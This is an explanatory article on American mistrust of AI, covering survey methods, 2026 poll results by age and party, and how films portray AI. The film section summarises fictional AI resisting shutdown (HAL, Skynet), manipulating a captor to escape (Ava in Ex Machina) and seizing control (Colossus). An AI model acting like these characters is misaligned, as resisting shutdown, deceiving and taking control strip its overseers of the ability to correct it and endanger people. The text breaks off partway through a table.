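# Public mistrust of AI: the influence of popular culture and of the race for AI dominance

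## What mistrust of AI means and how it is measured

Mistrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is the expectation that AI systems, or the companies and governments behind them, will not act reliably or in one's interest. A student who doubts a chatbot's facts mistrusts AI in this sense, as does a voter who thinks AI companies put profit before safety. Such attitudes matter to policy. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, the RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) cite earlier work in which trust in institutions affected whether people accepted new technologies and complied with the rules on them.

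The mistrust has two common explanations. The first is the influence of films and novels in which machines escape control. In an opinion article for The Blaze, a US outlet, Donald Kendal wrote that science fiction "primes the public to expect the worst", though he also listed job fears, low-quality AI content, dislike of large companies and warnings from AI developers as causes. The second explanation is that governments and companies describe AI as a race between countries.

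The explanation that fiction makes people mistrust AI holds only if four claims are true. First, films and novels must show AI mostly as a danger, above all through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Second, audiences must let stories they know are invented shape how they think about real products and companies. Third, this must make them more mistrustful. Fourth, the effect must last long enough, or recur often enough, to show up in national opinion. Researchers can test these claims, respectively, by counting portrayals, listening to how people explain their views, showing a film to some people and not to others, and asking the same questions again weeks later.

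The AI race is AI development described as a contest between countries, mainly the United States and China, that one side can win. AI dominance is a country's stated aim of leading all others in AI. Race rhetoric is public talk that uses the race to argue for a policy, such as faster development or lighter regulation.

For race rhetoric to cause mistrust, officials and executives must use it, and the public must hear it. Listeners must then conclude that people in a hurry will neglect safety, or that winning comes before the interests of ordinary citizens. Sargent and colleagues make a serious argument for that conclusion, writing that competition gives firms and states strong incentives to put speed, capability and market share ahead of caution. Finally, the conclusion must lower listeners' trust in the companies, the governments or the systems. Trust could easily rise instead, because a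 listener who comes to fear Chinese leadership in AI may rally behind her own country's companies.

### Five attitudes under one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the usual form of trust as "A trusts B to do X". A relies on B to be competent and willing to do X, and accepts the risk that B will let her down. The phrase "trust in AI" leaves out B and X, and pollsters fill these in differently. They also ask about worry and regulation, and headline writers then call all the answers "trust".

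Ruth is an invented respondent who works as a bookkeeper for a building firm. The table shows her answers to five questions, each on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

| Attitude | Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in an AI system's output | How far do you trust the answers that your chatbot gives you? | 8 |
| Trust in the companies | How far do you trust AI companies to act in the public's interest? | 2 |
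| Trust in government to manage AI | How far do you trust the government to manage AI well? | 3 |
| Concern about effects | How worried are you about what AI will do to jobs? | 9 |
| Support for regulation | How far do you support stricter safety rules for AI? | 9 |

Ruth's views are consistent. She checks the chatbot's sums every week and seldom finds a mistake, so she expects her employer to need fewer bookkeepers. She doubts that officials understand the technology, but she prefers clumsy rules to none. A pollster would count her as trusting after asking only about the chatbot's output, or as worried after asking only about jobs. Concern is worry about the effects of AI, and a person can feel a great deal of it while trusting and using AI every day.

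News reports blur these distinctions. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) presents one answer from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a judgment on whether people can trust AI. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, that answer concerned only AI-generated information. Kendal, in The Blaze, cites a poll on whether voters feel positive or negative about AI as proof that they do not trust it. Sargent and colleagues separated the attitudes more clearly, asking how important it is that a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems and, in a separate question, whom respondents would trust most to manage and operate them.

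Two further distinctions affect how to read a low trust score. First, distrust, philosophers' usual word for mistrust, is more than a lack of trust, because a person can also do neither, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who has never thought about AI companies neither trusts nor mistrusts them, but a questionnaire without a "don't know" box will push her to choose one or the other. Second, being let down by a thing differs from being let down by a person, because a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner, while a friend who breaks a promise betrays her. Mistrust of a chatbot's answers is often more like doubting the clock, but mistrust of the company that sells the chatbot also involves doubts about the company's motives.

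### When mistrust is warranted

Mistrust can be justified. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that the practical aim is to place trust in the trustworthy and refuse it to the untrustworthy. Trust is an attitude towards a person or institution, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or institution. People can therefore trust what is untrustworthy or mistrust what is trustworthy. O'Neill's examples are the investors who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was riskier than measles. In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejected "more trust" as a goal because it would include more trust in people like Madoff.

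A poll therefore cannot show whether the public is right. Polls record attitudes, and O'Neill complains that such attitudes "float free of evidence". She adds that people often view a type differently from a particular case, as when a customer thinks little of bank managers but relies on her own. People may likewise mistrust "AI" but rely on the AI program on their phone.

Trust in a system is warranted if it follows from the system's trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a causal test. Trust passes if it would change when someone changed how well the system does what users expect of it. Suppose a user trusts a program because its screens look polished. Polished screens and accurate predictions may go together, because a large budget pays for both. But if the predictions got worse and the screens stayed the same,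 she would trust the program as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted. The same test applies to mistrust, which is warranted if the system's failings cause it.

On this definition, a viewer whose mistrust comes wholly from a film has unwarranted mistrust, even if real AI systems happen to deserve it, because she would keep it however well they behaved. A citizen who mistrusts AI companies because they shorten safety tests to stay ahead of a rival has warranted mistrust, if they really do shorten them. If she has only heard a slogan about winning and knows nothing of the tests, she is closer to the film viewer. Finding the cause of someone's mistrust therefore doesn't settle whether AI companies deserve trust. That is a separate and harder question, since the untrustworthy, as O'Neill observes, have to hide what they are.

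### Samples and the margin of error

Most evidence on these attitudes comes from surveys, and their value depends first on who answers. To build a probability panel, a survey firm picks home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, then invites the people it reaches to take surveys regularly. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), for example, uses answers from 2,021 US adults on such a panel. An opt-in online sample consists of people who chose to sign up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers. Opt-in samples are popular because they cost less, according to a brief from OPRE (2024), a US government research office.

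Opt-in samples are cheaper but less accurate. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each type in 2021 and compared the answers with 28 official figures on subjects such as work, health and voting. The probability panels were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the extra error seems to have come from people who answered "yes" to almost anything. In a survey about AI, such people would say both that they trust it and that they fear it.

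Survey professionals do not all accept this ranking. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the type of sample is no longer a useful sign of quality. They work for a firm that sells both types, but they have a point about the weakness of probability panels. A firm running one knows the chance that it will pick an address, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part. A newer worry is that chatbots fill in online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific paid for the work and built the detector, which outsiders cannot yet check.

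Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error states how large that difference is likely to be. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if pollsters repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value. The margin is largest when *p* is one half, so pollsters normally use that value. With 1,400 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,400), or about 2.6 percentage points. If half the respondents say they mistrust AI, the true share probably lies between 47.4% and 52.6%.

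Pollsters often report a larger margin of error than the simple formula gives. EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) gives 3.3 points for the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll. The likely reason is weighting. Young people, for instance, answer surveys less often than old people, so pollsters give each young person's answer more weight, which makes the result less precise. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) states that it included the effect in the margin of a similar survey in May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults. The simple formula gives 2.7 points for that sample, and multiplying by the square root of 1.67 raises it to about 3.5, the margin the centre reports.

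The margin of error is larger for a comparison than for a single figure. If two separate polls each have a margin of 3.3 points, the change in an answer between them has a margin of about 4.7 (the square root of 3.3² + 3.3²). The gap between two rival answers within one poll has a margin of roughly twice the published figure, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls*. Margins are also larger for small groups. AP-NORC Center (2026) reports a margin of 4.0 points for a March sample of 1,150 adults, but 8.8 points for the 239 who were neither Republicans nor Democrats.

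The margin of error covers only chance in the choice of respondents, not misleading questions, careless answers or the missing views of people who hang up. Morris calculates in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* that about 23% of 10,443 US election polls missed the result by more than their theoretical margin, when chance alone would produce 5%. Pollsters who ask about AI have no election result to check their findings against. For opt-in samples, the formula for the margin has no basis, because nobody knows each person's chance of being included. AAPOR, the US pollsters' professional association, says in its guidance *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to these samples.

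### From correlation to experiment

A survey with a good sample can show what people think, but seldom why. Suppose a survey found more mistrust of AI among people who watch a lot of science fiction. The films might have caused the mistrust, people who already feared machines might seek out such films, or another trait, such as an interest in technology news, might lead to both. Statisticians can compare viewers with non-viewers of the same age, schooling and income, but they can adjust only for what the survey asked about.

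Randomisation deals with this problem. In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns respondents to groups that see different texts or questions, and everyone then answers the same question about trust. One group might read a politician's speech about beating China in AI while the other reads one about gardening. Because chance decided who read what, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the speeches. With 1,400 respondents in two equal groups, luck can easily produce a difference of up to about 5 percentage points. Many experimenters use this method to study framing, which means presenting the same subject with a different emphasis, for example on AI's benefits or on its risks.

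Opt-in samples are less of a problem in experiments, because random assignment works within any group of people, although the effect may differ in the wider population. A more serious limitation is that experimenters can show people a two-minute clip but cannot reproduce the influence of a childhood of robot films or years of political speeches. They also tend to ask their questions right after the clip, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

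Pollsters sometimes use trade-off questions, which make respondents choose between two goals, to learn what people would give up. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was a bigger risk to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. The question is worded as if strict rules could mean losing the lead, so respondents who think a country can have both strict rules and the best AI have no good way to say so.

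A conjoint experiment avoids tying the goals together. Respondents compare two proposals, for example two AI laws, and choose one. A computer randomly sets each feature, such as who inspects the systems, how long the safety tests last, and whether the country is likely to stay ahead of China. After many choices, researchers can work out how much each feature separately raised or lowered a proposal's chances. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2017) presents this as the remedy for a weakness of older survey experiments, in which a text changed several things at once and nobody could tell which of them had mattered. The choices are still hypothetical, as *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) makes plain, and a respondent who picks the stricter law does not have to live with its drawbacks.

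## What Americans say about AI in 2026

More Americans think badly of AI than think well of it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that used probability samples and finds this pattern in every one. The size of the gap depends on the question and the answer options.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the latest results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate Pew survey about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. For Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll asked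 the same about people's day-to-day lives. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society. ABC News published the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Source and dates (2026) | Adults surveyed | Subject of the question | Negative | In between or unsure | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
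| Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February | 5,119 | Effect on society | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| ABC News, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

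Much of the variation between polls comes from whether they offer a middle answer. Gallup's respondents could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. In the October poll, nearly everyone called AI either good or bad. The share of negative answers was 18 points higher than in Gallup's poll, but the share of positive answers was 33 points higher. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people in the middle seem to lean towards a good opinion when they have to pick a side. Pew does find more than five mainly worried people for each mainly excited one, as Roser says, but the ratio would probably be much lower without a middle answer.

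Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In the October poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 57% said that AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

Americans are more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society, but only 31% expected one on their own lives. The gap is wider for jobs. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 70% said AI would probably reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. People whose own experience of AI is harmless must get their view of its wider effects from elsewhere, perhaps from news, politicians, friends or films. Both common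 explanations of mistrust could therefore play a part, although the gap does not show which of these sources matters.

Opinion has stayed negative while use has grown. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew worded the question a little differently that year. Quinnipiac found that the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Trust in AI-generated information hardly changed, and only 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

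Most Americans also think AI is advancing too fast. In February, 63% told Pew so, while 2% said "too slowly". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The two results are less similar than they look, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's picked one of the three speeds. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September what US AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public would slow development but not stop it.

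### The trend since 2021

In Pew's surveys, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has barely moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

Some of the change since 2021 may come from wording. Roser notes that Pew's question that year referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples of what they do. Such mild examples may have led people to express less concern. Pew still treats the results as one trend, and a 15-point rise is large for a change in wording.

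Fiction is unlikely to have caused the jump, because films about rebellious machines were already decades old by 2022. ChatGPT, which most American chatbot users have tried, was released that year. A constant influence can sustain concern, but it cannot easily raise it by 14 points in a year. Old stories may still have shaped how people reacted to the new product.

The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup describes the rise as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes. Pew's figures don't show this fall and rise.

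Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch between Gallup and Pew. With about 3,300 people in each of two polls, sampling error would seldom produce a change of more than about 2.4 points, or about 3 after allowing for weighting. Gallup's eight-point rise is well beyond that, if its 2025 sample was of similar size. Pew's changes since 2023 are all within that range. Timing does not explain the difference in 2026 either, since Gallup and Pew conducted their surveys only about six weeks apart.

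The more likely reason is that the two organisations measure different attitudes. Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, and Gallup asks whether they think it does more harm or more good. Suppose Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, had answered both surveys each time. In 2023 she had heard mainly about fake pictures and cheating students, so she told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. By 2025 a chatbot was saving her an hour a day, so she said the harm and good were equal. In 2026 her firm dismissed a colleague whose work the chatbot could do, and she went back to her first answer. Because she was more concerned than excited the whole time, her answers would have changed Gallup's figure twice without changing Pew's.

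Quinnipiac's results support this reading. Quinnipiac also asks about harm and good, and the share of people expecting more harm in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so on balance much of the increase came from people who had been undecided. In September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. Two pollsters who asked about harm thus found a clear rise while Pew's question about feelings showed almost none. Gallup's earlier fall has less support, because Quinnipiac's comparison goes back only to 2025.

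Opinion also moved in opposite directions among different groups, though Pew's total stayed level. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited. The figures come from Pew Research Center and its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Group | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
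|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

### What people fear

Job loss is the fear about AI that pollsters document most often, and it is growing. In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. These answers are forecasts and don't measure fear directly, though few people would welcome job losses.

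Worry about data security is about as common. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% more secure. Some pollsters find that privacy worries people more than jobs do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's likely impact in 13 areas. Personal privacy and data security ranked worst, with 69% expecting a negative impact, followed by children's safety online and jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm (57% to 16%). In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) described a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. For job creation, the figures were 56% and 21%.

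In an October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any risk listed. Smaller shares saw a high risk of job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), economic inequality (54%) and human extinction (33%). The item about decisions refers to people relying too much on AI, not to humans losing control of AI.

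How pollsters ask the question affects the ranking of loss of control and extinction more than the ranking of other fears about AI. Large majorities express concern when asked about the danger on its own. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, about as many as said the same of protecting workers. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when the same poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

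The figures of 73% and 33% for human survival are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a threat and still think the risk is low. Roser takes Quinnipiac's result to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is fair if even a small risk counts. The result does not show that most Americans expect a catastrophe or think about one often.

Both polls described the danger to respondents. An open question, which lets people name their own worries, is a better guide to what comes to mind first. Job loss was already one of the top reasons for Americans' concern in 2021, according to Pew Research Center. The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed for their article on the AP-NORC poll also talked mostly about ordinary harms. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, put the loss of jobs, including his own, first. Kelly Opp of New Mexico thought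 that AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections, and Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, worried about children and privacy. Only Theusch is quoted on killer robots, recalling the film *Terminator* and saying, "People relate to that".

Three interviews that journalists picked for an article are weak evidence, but they agree with the answers to the forced-choice question in Quinnipiac's poll. Loss of control alarms most people when a pollster raises it, but they seem to think of jobs and privacy sooner. If films were the main source of mistrust, people would probably mention rebellious machines first. However, stories may create a general unease that people then attach to more respectable worries such as employment, and polls of this kind cannot rule that out.

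AI also ranks high among Americans' fears in general. Chapman University's annual survey of those fears included questions about AI for the first time in April 2026, according to the Greek news article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* on Gazzetta.gr. Of 1,221 adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. About as many (51.8%) feared that a loved one would fall seriously ill. Harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

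### Young adults

Adults under 30 used to be the least worried age group and are now among the most worried. Pew found 31% of them more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 55% in 2026, while the share mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%. For people over 30, most of the increase in concern came before 2024. Among those aged 50 to 64, concern has since dropped by 12 points, which helps explain why the national total stayed level.

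Gallup found that young adults' attitudes to AI began to worsen a year before national attitudes, which were still improving in 2025. The share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In the October poll that ABC News reported, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Young people still use AI products. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, about twice the share among older people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 26% of those born between 1997 and 2008 thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 6% of those born before 1946. Yet 81% of the youngest group, who have the most working years ahead of them, expected fewer job opportunities, more than in any other generation. Like Ruth, many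 of them seem to trust AI's answers but dread its effects.

In a few polls, younger adults appear less worried about AI than older ones. YouGov (2026) found in May and June that 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Younger people were also somewhat less likely to expect job losses in a survey of 2,064 adults that YouGov ran for CBS News in May. By contrast, AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Pew found that 73% of people under 30 expect fewer jobs, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over.

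The different age groupings may explain part of the disagreement, because an under-45 group mixes students with parents of teenagers. The samples also differ. YouGov uses opt-in samples, in which young adults' answers can be badly wrong. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3% did. The probability surveys therefore deserve more weight on differences by age.

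### Democrats and Republicans

In Pew Research Center's surveys, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024. Republicans' concern then fell while Democrats' concern kept rising, and the parties were almost level in June 2025. A year later, concern was seven points higher among Democrats. Pew traces the change to the two ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in either party.

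Other pollsters also find Democrats more worried than Republicans, often by a wider margin. In October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious in September. 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told ABC News and its partners that the risk of extinction was high.

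One likely reason is that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. Between 2024 and 2026, Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced a Democrat as president. Gottfried and colleagues found that over the same period, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The most committed supporters moved furthest, which also suggests that people followed their party leaders. Expectations about jobs may have contributed too. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce employment rose by 17 points in those two years, while the Republican share barely changed.

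Democrats and Republicans may also have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In YouGov's late-May poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In AP-NORC's late-September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about half of Republicans did. Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it, and Republicans may have followed him. If so, talk of a race with China made Republicans less worried about AI. However, the two pollsters use different kinds of sample, so the change may be smaller than it seems.

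Fiction does not help to explain the reversal. Democrats and Republicans would have had to start watching very different films within three years.

### The public and the experts

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* summarises Pew surveys from 2024, in which 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was even larger on how people do their jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive impact. The public was more hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive impact. Since those surveys, Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the number of jobs.

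The gap between experts and the public does not prove that the public is mistaken. Experts know more about what AI systems can do, but they have also chosen to work on AI, and many earn a living from its success. An engineer can judge whether a program will do a bookkeeper's work better than the bookkeeper, but knowledge of software is little help in predicting whether the bookkeeper will be better off.

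Greater knowledge doesn't seem to calm ordinary people either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, by 44% to 12%. These groups are based on people's estimates of their own knowledge, which are unreliable.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that regular users of AI are much less negative about it than other people. In Chapman University's survey, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. National concern has not fallen as chatbots have spread, which suggests that using AI does not strongly reassure people.

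## How films and novels portray AI

Researchers who have counted portrayals find that AI is a threat in roughly two-fifths to half of the films about it. That is a smaller share than one would expect if fiction makes people mistrust AI. It also conflicts with the common view that most fictional AI is dangerous, as in the title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). However, many of the most famous fictional machines are hostile, and in a good number of the other films the villains are the people who build or own the AI.

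### Four hopes and four fears

Stories about intelligent machines are much older than computers. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) starts with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help him in his forge. It follows the stories from trusty helpers like these to runaway creations that replace humanity.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys about 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts their ideas into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a matching fear. According to *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024), the works included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that is still in print, and non-fiction such as *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

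| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Transcendence* (2014): a woman uploads her dying husband's mind to a computer |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E* (2008): people live idly on a spaceship while machines do everything |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
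| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | *The Terminator* (1984): a defence computer attacks humanity |

Even if machines never rebel and do exactly what people ask, people can lose their identity, their usefulness or each other's company. The passengers in *WALL-E*, for example, are helpless because their machines serve them so well.

The wish for dominance leads to the fear of uprising because the abilities a machine needs to dominate others would also help it turn on the people who use it. "Dominance" here means power over anyone, not only a country's lead in AI. Suppose a ruler gives a machine command of his weapons to gain power over a rival. To win, the machine must react faster than any general, make its own plans and keep fighting when the enemy tries to disable it. Each of these abilities also makes the machine harder for the ruler to stop. In a Cambridge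 lecture, Dihal says that the same is true of hopes for AI in general, because the human-like qualities a machine would need to fulfil them would also let it choose not to.

Cave and Dihal's scheme identifies themes but does not measure how common each one is. Its categories are also broad. Baker finds all four fears in both *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*, a film about police who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

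### How the machines escape control

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). The word comes from *robota*, a Slavic word for work, and Čapek thought of his robots as forced labourers, according to CTech's *Robots in movies*. In the play, a company manufactures robots as cheap workers and governments arm them as soldiers. After a scientist makes some of them more like humans, they come to resent their masters, revolt and kill almost everyone.

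In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake. When HAL reports a fault that they cannot find, they plan to disconnect it. HAL kills one of them and refuses to let the other back into the ship. The survivor forces his way in and switches HAL off.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a supercomputer called Colossus sole control of the country's nuclear missiles, so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and demands a link to it. When the two countries' leaders cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the leaders restore it. Colossus then takes control of the world to end war, a version of the task its builders gave it.

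Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator*, becomes self-aware, decides that humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It then builds robots to hunt the survivors and sends one back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to their leader. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), adds that Skynet attacked after its operators tried to shut it down.

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines that people built as servants have already rebelled and won. They use human bodies as an energy source and keep human minds in a simulated world, so hardly anyone knows there is anything to resist.

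In *Ex Machina* (2014), a technology billionaire builds a humanoid robot called Ava, keeps it locked in his house, and invites a young programmer to judge whether it is conscious. Ava wins the programmer's sympathy and persuades him to help it escape, then kills the billionaire and leaves the programmer trapped inside.

People lose control of AI for different reasons in these stories. The robots in *R.U.R.* and *The Matrix* rebel against servitude, Skynet defends itself, and Ava wants to escape, but HAL and Colossus are trying to carry out their orders.

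### AI and rival superpowers

*Colossus* is one of several stories in which countries build dangerous machines because they fear each other. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a US military computer and nearly causes a nuclear war by starting what he thinks is a game. The computer stops only after it has simulated every version of the conflict and found no winner. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* stops helping people to win wars because it considers war illogical.

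The theme returned in 2025 with *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*. Its villain is the Entity, an AI program that seizes the nuclear powers' missiles one country at a time. In the previous film, governments competed to capture the Entity instead of agreeing to destroy it, because each wanted its power. The story thus moves from dominance to uprising, as Cave and Dihal describe. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), a military robot also turns on its makers, but the heroes defeat it with another robot's help. The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) presents both the promises of AI developers and warnings of catastrophe.

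These plots make it harder to separate the two common explanations of mistrust, popular culture and the race for AI dominance. Someone who hears a president promise to win the AI race may conclude that hurry will lead to disaster. That conclusion could come from the speech itself or from having read *Colossus*.

### How often AI is the enemy

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, has the largest count of AI characters. It used a model trained to classify more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia by whether the film had an AI character and whether that character was a friend or an enemy. About half of the AI characters were villains.

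Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, examined far fewer films but looked at the structure of each story. The study covers 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, reports the results. AI endangers society in 15 films and individuals in 14. In another 21, an AI must escape from humans who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. A further 20 are about love, family or friendship between people and AI. (These counts add up to 70, one fewer than the sample.)

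Two other studies also found hostile and friendly machines in similar proportions. Oliveira and Yadollahi studied robots that interact socially with people in 34 films and film series. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages in the synopses of 113 films by similar vocabulary.

| Source | Material | AI as a threat | Other portrayals |
|---|---|---|---|
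| Stat Significant | AI characters in over 24,000 film summaries | About half | About half |
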